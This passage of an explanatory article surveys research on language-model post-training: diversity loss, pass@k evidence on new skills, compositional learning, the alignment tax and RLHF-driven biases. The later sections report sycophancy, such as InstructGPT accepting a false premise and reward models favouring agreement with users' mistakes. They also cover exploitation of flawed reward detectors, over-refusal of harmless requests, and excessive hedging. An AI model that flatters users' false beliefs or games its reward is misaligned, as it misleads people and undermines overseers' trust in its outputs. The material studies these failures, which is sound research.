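With $k = 256$, this is about 198 when $p$ is one in a thousand and practically zero when $p$ is one in eight. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100 per cent. Further training on it can't raise that figure, but it can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often.

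However, a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts may have a $p$ well below one in eight. If the model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it will sometimes succeed by luck within eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 40 per cent. Chen and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they treat every problem with one success as finished.

Their intervention gives stronger evidence. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the original model's. The model can still learn from these problems if wrong answers receive a reward of −1, because making those answers less likely makes untried solutions more likely. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate. This suggests that the choice of problems is a cause of narrowing, though the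 evidence so far covers only one model and one kind of task.

### How the causes fit the stages

Olmo 3 Think lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety during SFT, before it had trained on any preferences or rewards, so neither typicality bias nor the reward objective can have caused that loss directly. Overfitting to a small dataset is also unlikely, since Think trained on about 2.3 million examples. Narrow training examples are a more plausible cause, because Instruct regained variety in its second round of SFT.

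Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly. The two models that wrote Think's SFT examples had been through it, and if it had narrowed their answers, SFT on those examples would have narrowed Think's too. Testing this would require SFT data from the same teacher before and after its reinforcement learning.

The large drop in diversity between Kirk and colleagues' SFT and RLHF models and Instruct's losses at DPO support a cause in the preference stage, but they don't distinguish a narrow target from a preference for familiar text. Both act through the same reward, and both predict that repeated answers to one prompt become more alike. The fall in across-input diversity may help distinguish them. The formula for $\pi^*$ applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain why answers to *different* prompts should converge, whereas a reward for conventional style could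 cause this. A direct test would be to train two models on the same comparisons, correcting for typicality in only one model's set.

Olmo 3's RLVR stage seems to contradict the argument about reward maximisation. It has no KL penalty to preserve variety, yet on average it removed little variety, and the RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of theirs. If the length of training matters as much as Chen and colleagues' results suggest, most of these runs may have been too short to cause much narrowing. Instruct had a large loss at RLVR on school maths, where it already solved most problems, as would be expected from overtraining.

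The template's effect is harder to isolate. People normally run base models without a template and tuned models with one, so the two differ in both weights and prompt. Separating these effects would require running every checkpoint with and without the template and counting only the acceptable answers.

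## Task skill: what fine-tuning adds and what it brings out

Developers accept the loss of variety because tuned models complete far more of the tasks people give them. Researchers disagree about whether this extra ability is something new that fine-tuning teaches the model, or whether fine-tuning only gets the model to use what it learned in pretraining. For example, GPT-3 responded to the Moon landing prompt with more requests, but it may still have been able to explain the landing.

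### Having a skill and showing it

A model *has* a skill if some practical method gets correct answers out of it, such as putting worked examples in the prompt or drawing many samples. It *shows* the skill if a plain request is enough. It is *reliable* if nearly every attempt succeeds. Pass@1 depends on all three, so a higher pass@1 after fine-tuning doesn't show which one improved. On school maths, Olmo 3 Think improved mostly in reliability.

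Some gains come only from better formatting. Maths benchmarks usually expect the final answer in a box, and base models often fail to box it correctly. In their RLVR experiments, Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the right answer. This looser rule raised the base model's score on all four of their benchmarks. They conclude that short RLVR runs partly teach a model to format its answers as expected.

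Having a skill is also a matter of degree. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in any thousand attempts. With an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution. Saying that a base model "already has" a skill therefore means little without specifying a number of attempts or some other limit on the effort needed to produce a correct solution.

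### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known statement that post-training mostly brings out existing skills is the *superficial alignment hypothesis* in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, here meaning the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

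"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. Of the examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, the researchers wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The model received no preference training or reinforcement learning.

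Crowd workers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Claude's in 46 per cent, Bard's in 58 per cent and that of text-davinci-003, OpenAI's RLHF model, in 65 per cent. LIMA also did better than a version of LLaMA 65B that the researchers had fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. This last comparison is the best test of fine-tuning because both models started from the same base model. The other four models also differed from LIMA in their pretraining, so those results can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

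On 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, 45 per cent of LIMA's answers were excellent, close to the 50 per cent on a general sample. LIMA could also hold a coherent conversation although its training examples contained no conversations, and adding 30 sample dialogues greatly improved its conversations. Thirty dialogues can't teach a model how conversation works, so most of that skill must have come from pretraining.

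The experiment shows that a little fine-tuning can bring out a lot of existing ability, but it doesn't rule out that more fine-tuning adds new ability. Most of the test prompts were open-ended requests, and the crowd workers chose the answer they preferred, so the results would barely have changed if further training had taught a model to solve harder maths problems.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) went further and changed no weights. Its method, Urial, gives the base model a few-shot prompt of good answers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) accepts that Urial and LIMA can produce an aligned model "to a certain degree", but argues that neither measures how much of what alignment teaches is superficial.

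*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis never defines "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Its supporters rely on three different kinds of evidence: that a model can be adapted with a few examples, by changing a few of its parameters, or with a good prompt. Critics have used the same vagueness to attack it. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does a job. Supporters and critics could then debate how much added information a pretrained model needs to perform a task well. Without a limit on that information, the hypothesis can't be disproved, because supporters can claim that the base model already had any skill that appears after further training.

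### Base models with hundreds of attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test what RLVR adds. For maths, they compared the base models of Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions trained directly with RLVR. They gave every model the same prompts, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

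On single attempts, the RLVR models were clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RLVR version in 128 attempts. One RLVR model started nearly 30 per cent ahead of its base model but eventually fell behind. The pattern was the same in programming and in maths problems with pictures, although the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

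Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems it had rarely solved, and for five of the six on the AIME. In programming, guessing a correct answer is almost impossible because it has to pass every test.

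They conclude that RLVR makes correct solutions more likely but that the base model could already produce them. The base model solved nearly all the AIME problems that the RLVR model solved. It also assigned the RLVR model's answers probabilities as high as those of its own more typical answers, but this test covered only two problems with 16 answers each, so it adds little evidence.

Several remedies failed to remove the gap. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight helped slightly, as did raising the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The temperature result suggests that low entropy is only part of the cause. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which is similar to Kirk and colleagues' result for RLHF.

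*Distillation*, which is SFT on answers from a stronger model, gave the opposite result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This counts against a strong reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which describes SFT as teaching format. SFT can evidently add skill if the examples contain reasoning that the model would otherwise almost never produce.

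### What a falling pass@k can hide

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to interpret pass@k curves. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large $k$ stays level or falls, RLVR has mainly shifted probability among solutions the model could already produce. If the model now solves problems that it previously could not solve in the same number of attempts, its reasoning capacity has grown. According to the paper, standard RLVR should produce the first outcome because it has nothing to reinforce on a problem without successful attempts.

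Applying this rule to a benchmark average can hide gains, because losses on other problems can cancel them out. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that their base model had failed all 256 times. A "non-trivial fraction" of them became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems as training went on, so average pass@256 fell. They attribute the drop to overtraining and don't take it as evidence that RLVR teaches nothing.

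The same reasoning limits their finding, because repeated sampling can't show that a model lacks a skill. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. If RLVR makes the solution ten times as likely, the tuned model has about a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts, and the problem may then be counted as newly solvable even though the base model could already solve it.

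The method they built on this diagnosis provides better evidence. It gives the most weight to problems that the model has failed in every recent attempt. The table compares it with GRPO, and each cell gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | Base model | After GRPO | After reweighted RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 77.5 / 93.0 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
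| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 10.8 / 46.7 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

So RLVR doesn't have to lower pass@256. On the AIME it rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a large gain, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the model solved three more. On MATH-500 the base model already solves over 96 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, which leaves little room for a new skill to show up.

### Building new skills from old ones

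This ceiling is one reason some researchers turned to artificial tasks. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model made-up rules for transforming strings of letters. One rule might reverse a string and another might double its last letter. The model first learned each rule separately, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one rule after another, such as turning "cat" into "tac" and then "tacc".

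After this training, the model could combine pairs of rules it had never seen together and handle chains of more than two rules, though its training had included no chains that long. The ability carried over to a different task as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced none of these results. In a blog post on the work, Yuan and colleagues say that the pessimistic conclusion from pass@k holds only on tasks where the base model already does well with repeated attempts.

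In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with invented biographies. Their questions require a model to combine a fact memorised in training with one given in the prompt. For example, the prompt may name a company's new chief editor, and the model has to recall who her business partner is and what he does. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by SFT either on the two skills separately (recalling facts and reading them from the prompt) or on combined questions, then tested it on three kinds of combined questions.

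| SFT data | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Reinforcement learning on combined questions then improved the first model greatly and the second hardly at all. On relations that no training question had mentioned, such as "advisor", the model that had started from separate skills ended up well ahead. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning as a "synthesizer" of skills, provided that the model has the components first. They also say that SFT on the combined questions produced rote memorisation. The 18 per cent supports this, but the 76 per cent doesn't, because a model that had only memorised its training chains could not answer three quarters of the questions about new ones.

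Reinforcement learning does not always teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when the SFT data included some two-part chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve every part separately. The paper describes this result as "in tension" with those of Yuan and colleagues.

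The difference may depend on how often each model succeeded before reinforcement learning began. Cheng and colleagues' model already answered between 24 and 35 per cent of the combined questions, so it had many correct answers to reinforce. In *Select and Improve*, the training problems had at least three parts, and a model that had never linked even two may have produced too few correct answers to learn from. Researchers could test this directly by reporting the starting success rate in each experiment and varying it while keeping the task the same.

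In most of these studies, training on the parts alone wasn't enough. When Yuan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to single rules, their model got better at those but still couldn't combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematics, where models often scored above 69 per cent on each of two skills but usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks worked better than training on their components for problems about data structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on prompts that joined pairs of existing problems. Its accuracy on chains of three rose to 74 per cent, compared with 46 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the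 original model would have found the answers with enough tries.

Some combinations are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 2, 3, 4 and 5, the player can make 45 with a balanced expression, (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), in which each half uses two numbers, or 46 with a nested one, 2 × (3 + (4 × 5)), in which each step sits inside the next. With reinforcement learning alone, models learned to solve longer puzzles than those in training and used arrangements they hadn't seen. They mastered balanced expressions first and remained weak on nested ones.

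Learning a method that isn't a combination of known skills seems to be even harder. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a different strategy from the one used in training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more success on invented programming problems. After a long period of fruitless exploration, models improved suddenly, using procedures that the paper says the original models lacked. The training first rewarded partial progress, which provided something to reinforce before the models could write correct programs, and later rewarded only fully correct ones.

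Both sides can be right, because they test different claims. Yue and colleagues examined RLVR models that other groups had trained on ordinary maths and code, and found little sign of new skills. They leave open whether much longer training would change this. The artificial experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems it could not solve in practice before, if someone designs the training for that purpose. Whether such a skill is new depends partly on how "new" is defined, since a model that knows two rules has some chance, however small, of applying them in the right order.

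Artificial tasks also let researchers check whether a "new" method was in a model's training data, which repeated sampling can't show. Nobody can search all the text a commercial model was trained on. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial grammar with a known pretraining distribution. It's uncertain, though, how much rewriting symbols has in common with proving a theorem.

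### SFT and reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks

If reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills and SFT teaches it to copy, reinforcement learning should do better on unfamiliar tasks. Kirk and colleagues saw something like this with RLHF, which did better than SFT on instructions with several linked steps. Chu, Zhai and colleagues made the claim more generally in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In one task, they trained models to play a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings were all worth 10 during training, and the researchers then changed those values. The SFT models did well under the old rule but often failed under the new one, while models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning did better under the new rule.

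Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the experiment and got the same failure, but traced it to the training prompts. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training prompt used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves. When the researchers renamed the moves at test time, for example to the numbers 1 to 4, a Qwen model's success rate dropped from 98 per cent to zero.

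Lin and colleagues built a fake version of the test to find out what the model had lost. The prompt asked for numbers, but the scoring program still accepted only the old words. The model succeeded 93 per cent of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instruction, presumably because the instructions had never varied in training and it could do the task without using them.

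They then changed the SFT data in two ways. The first change gave the moves different random names in each example and stated the names in the prompt. The second replaced bare answers with written reasoning that ends in an answer. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in Sokoban as percentages. Training used small grids with one box.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed 1 to 4 | Moves renamed to odd symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
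|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91 | 89 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 28 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 100 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 55 | 10 |

Training on varied move names fixed the model's trouble with renamed moves but made it somewhat worse at harder puzzles. Adding written reasoning helped with the harder puzzles, and combining both changes beat reinforcement learning in every column of the results. So SFT failed in the original experiment at least partly because its training data was too narrow.

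The table doesn't show that SFT can replace reinforcement learning. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3 model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task, and they kept only the solutions that worked, so the SFT models were learning from what reinforcement learning had found. The reinforcement learning baseline also looks weak. With a Llama model, it reached only 43 per cent on familiar Sokoban puzzles, where every SFT variant scored above 90. When the card game used five cards instead of four, though, the same Llama model did better with reinforcement learning (37 per cent) than with the best SFT data (23 per cent).

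Both papers are mostly about instructions and difficulty within one game, so neither supports a general claim about memorising and generalising. Their results are consistent with each other if what helps is training on varied, successful reasoning. Reinforcement learning produces such reasoning during training, and SFT can work about as well when its training data includes it. That would also explain why distillation helped so much in Yue and colleagues' experiment, but not why next-token training on Yuan and colleagues' composition data failed.

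### The alignment tax

Fine-tuning can also destroy skills. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during post-training the *alignment tax*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general benchmarks, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the model before alignment and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model after it.

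A model can score lower without having lost the knowledge or skill being tested. A model that learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, and a benchmark counts each refusal as a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues list badly calibrated refusals among the possible causes of lower scores, along with poor data and training settings.

One remedy is to keep rehearsing the old material. The extra term that OpenAI added to InstructGPT's objective, after RLHF had lowered its benchmark scores, does this by rewarding the model for predicting pretraining text:

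$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to old skills relative to the new reward. If a step towards higher reward would make the model much worse at predicting French text, for example, this term counteracts that step. But rehearsal needs extra computation, and someone has to choose the text and the weight.

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that SFT models forgot more than RL models when they learned a new task, and that models whose output distribution had moved further tended to forget more. They explain this by the fact that reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just generated. These answers are already likely under the current model, so learning from them tends to keep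 its output distribution close to what it was.

Suppose a model solves a new kind of problem by method A 45 per cent of the time and by method B 5 per cent of the time, and gets it wrong the other half. If reinforcement learning removes the errors and keeps the ratio between the two methods, the model ends up using A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. Its KL divergence from the original model is then $\log 2$, or 0.69, the smallest possible for a model that makes no mistakes. If it ends up using only A, the divergence is still only 0.80. But if the SFT demonstrations all use method B, a model that copies them perfectly has a divergence of $\log 20$, or 3.0. All three models answer every problem correctly, but the SFT model has changed much more, so its training had more opportunity to damage something else.

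This account predicts that SFT should forget less if the demonstrations resemble what the model would have written anyway. It also suggests constraining an SFT model to stay close to the original. Lin and colleagues tried this in their two games by penalizing changes to either the weights or the output probabilities. The penalty improved on plain SFT when they renamed the moves, but less than varied prompts did. Keeping the model close to the original could also slightly reduce performance on familiar and harder puzzles. These results don't contradict *RL's Razor*, because the tests measured performance on variants of the new task rather than the loss of old skills.

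Sun and colleagues object that penalties of this kind shrink every change, harmful or not. Their alternative is to remove only the part of each update that interferes with general skills. A training step moves the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, and the resulting change in the loss on some general task $i$ is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta + \Delta\theta) - \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) \approx \langle g_i, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

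where $g_i$ is the gradient of that loss. If the step is at right angles to $g_i$, the loss on the general task hardly changes. They therefore compute gradients on small samples of general data, for example on reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and subtract from each safety update whatever lies in the directions those gradients span:

$$\tilde{g}_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U U^{\top} g_{\text{safe}}$$

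The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions. In two dimensions, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and general skill depends only on the first coordinate, the projected gradient is (0, 4). The protected directions shift as the weights change, so the method recalculates them at regular intervals.

When SFT was followed by DPO on safety data, the method raised the average gain across benchmarks from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This suggests that interference between gradients causes part of the alignment tax. But the average appears to combine safety scores with general ones, so it doesn't show how much forgetting the method prevented. Both models had also been through post-training before the experiment, so Sun and colleagues measured how much ability is lost by adding safety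 training, not by turning a base model into an assistant. The approximation holds only for small steps and covers only the sampled skills, so a model could still lose an ability that wasn't sampled.

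## Output quality: what people prefer and what is correct

A model can keep all its old skills and still write answers that people don't want. Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer. Contractors labelled about 57 per cent of the prompts in InstructGPT's dataset as requests for open-ended writing or ideas, and only about 18 per cent as classification or question answering. The quality of a response to an open-ended request depends largely on what people prefer, and preference training optimises for that directly. But raters can reward a correct answer to a factual question only if they recognise that it is correct.

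### When judging is easier than writing

SFT can at best reproduce its demonstrations. Preference training can go further, because the model writes several answers and a person only has to recognise the best one. Karpathy guessed that this is why RLHF works. To estimate the possible gain, suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve. The best of four answers is then, on average, about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of nine about 1.5. If a rater's impressions have a correlation of $\rho$ with real quality, the answer they pick is on average $\rho$ times as far above the mean. With nine answers, a rater with $\rho = 0.8$ picks one that is about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while a rater with $\rho = 0.2$ picks one that is about 0.3 above. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more common, so raters have better answers to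 choose from in the next round.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds an argument from learning theory. Demonstrations are all positive examples, so a careless teacher who leaves out an important case can lead the learner to a wrong rule. A learner that produces its own answers and is scored on them can find out that the rule is wrong. Goldberg is less convinced by the popular argument that SFT penalises a model for wording a good answer differently, because SFT works well in practice.

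The haiku suits Karpathy's argument because a reader can take in five haiku in a minute, count the syllables and say which has the best image. Chaudhari and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can write down criteria for a funny reply precisely enough to train on them, but people can still tell whether a reply made them laugh. Raters differ in taste, which lowers $\rho$, but most can tell a good haiku from a bad one.

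The argument is much more doubtful for long technical proofs. It may still hold for an expert with plenty of time, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. But a single false step can invalidate the whole proof, and a rater who judges each step correctly 99 per cent of the time will judge every step of a 200-step proof correctly only 13 per cent of the time. In a few minutes, a rater can see whether a proof is tidy, confidently written and complete, but a wrong proof can also have these qualities. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. This avoids bad labels but leaves the reward model with few examples of correct proofs.

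If the proof is in a formal language, a program can check it and RLVR can replace the rater. The problem remains for other hard tasks. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats it as roughly the same problem as supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors.

### InstructGPT's comparison of the three kinds of model

The InstructGPT paper was the first large comparison of base, SFT and RLHF models on general requests. Ouyang and colleagues trained each kind at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with GPT-3's architecture. Contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. To give the base model a fair chance, two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompt, and the team chose the one that gave GPT-3's answers the highest reward-model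 score.

The table shows how often contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to each of the other models' answers. FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks with instructions, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each.

| Opponent | Preference for InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| SFT on contractors' demonstrations | 73 ± 2% |
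| SFT on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| SFT on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

RLHF clearly improved on SFT. InstructGPT beat the SFT model and the well-prompted base model by about the same margin, so this comparison doesn't clearly show whether SFT was better than prompting. Ouyang and colleagues did find that it was better when they compared every model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. There were far fewer demonstrations than academic task examples, but training on the demonstrations produced a better assistant, probably because they resembled what customers ask for.

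In the best-known result, contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They still preferred it when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt, so GPT-3's tendency to continue a document instead of answering can't be the only reason. But the preference doesn't show that the smaller model was more skilled. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday scenes continue, it scored 55 per cent without examples, while GPT-3 scored 78 per cent.

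Ouyang and colleagues checked two possible sources of bias. The test prompts came from people who were already using earlier InstructGPT models, which might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. However, both groups came from the same agencies, and most comparisons had only one rater. The results therefore describe the preferences of a small group, mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia, who were following OpenAI's instructions.

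Preference training may add less to models trained with more recent SFT. On stories, Olmo 3 models beat their base model in more than 90 per cent of comparisons after SFT alone, although that base model was a weak baseline. OpenAI's small number of demonstrations may partly explain the gap between SFT and RLHF in 2022.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody can accurately predict this, followed by a list of factors such as the size and density of the cannonball. They suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model may have learned to reward hedging. This could also explain why janus found that text-davinci-002 so often wrote that there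 is no one answer, since OpenAI had trained it on highly rated samples.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how such a habit grows. Let $g(y)$ measure any feature of an answer, such as its length or whether it hedges. Since the ideal RLHF model $\pi^*$ reweights the reference model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, the average of $g$ changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

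The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$. Training then increases the feature, even if raters liked those answers for another reason.

RLHF can greatly amplify a slight preference among raters, and length is the simplest case. Suppose an SFT model writes short and long answers equally often, and raters prefer the long one 55 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal RLHF model writes long answers 88 per cent of the time.

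Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake, because they can contain more information. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward based only on length, which reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT in their experiments. This casts doubt on many win rates, because a judge that also prefers longer answers will confirm the improvement. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF models, for example, may have had higher win rates than their SFT models partly because they wrote longer answers to instructions. Comparing only answers of similar length would remove this advantage, but it would also hide any real benefit of the extra detail.

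### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Ouyang and colleagues give an early example of a model going along with a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there are many theories, and that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. GPT-3 accepted the premise too, so this example doesn't show that RLHF was the cause. Ouyang and colleagues thought the training data contained too few prompts with false premises.

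Raters' preferences are another possible cause. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues work out when such a preference makes a trained model more sycophantic. If the reference model agrees with a false belief with probability $p$, the change in that probability is

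$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that agree with the user and $m_0$ is its average over answers that correct the user. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward 0.2 higher than every correcting one, and $\beta = 0.1$. A model that agreed 20 per cent of the time before training should then agree 65 per cent of the time. If it agreed only once in 1,000 answers, the rate rises to just 0.7 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest on questions where the model already wavers.

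Training can make a model agree with users' mistakes more often even when the reward favours corrections on average. Suppose 20 per cent of answers agree with the user before training, and the rest are corrections with a reward of 0. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers have a reward of −0.3, while the tenth is unusually charming and has a reward of 1.0. At $\beta = 1$, training lowers agreement slightly, to 19 per cent. At $\beta = 0.1$, it raises agreement to almost 100 per cent, because the model gives the charming answers almost every time. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect can change direction like this as training pushes harder towards high rewards.

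The reward depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, so a few errors that they strongly dislike can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine out of ten equally common pairs, and only 10 per cent of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are then slightly negative (−0.04), so a perfectly fitted reward model gives corrections a higher reward on average.

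Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set to check whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but adds that they are not sure. In another, the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model.

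The reward models favoured corrections on most prompts and agreement on others, so their effect should depend on the prompt. Shapira and colleagues tested this by sampling several answers from an SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Drawing more samples made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. A version of the same model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model. The sampling experiment is better evidence that the reward is responsible, because the researchers could use answers from a different model to predict the direction of the change for each group of prompts.

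Who rates the answers may also matter. Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user out of politeness, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are common, this bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they hold the belief in question. InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated answers to customers' prompts, which should reduce the effect. The risk is greater when users of a chat product rate the answers they receive. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 and blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Nobody has yet directly compared ratings from people who wrote the prompts with ratings from people who didn't.

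The remedy they propose is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the example with a constant reward gap of 0.2, this gives $\lambda = 0.2$, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 20 per cent. The penalty only stops training from making the model worse. Shapira and colleagues prove that it changes the RLHF model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and choosing the best of several samples.

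Penalising agreement with a user's false beliefs is difficult in practice because the training program has to detect agreement, which is often implicit in what an answer leaves out. If the program makes systematic errors, the model can learn to exploit them during reinforcement learning. The program also has to identify which of the user's beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would train the model to contradict people who are right. This is easy for questions with known answers, but an ordinary correctness check would often work just as well for those.

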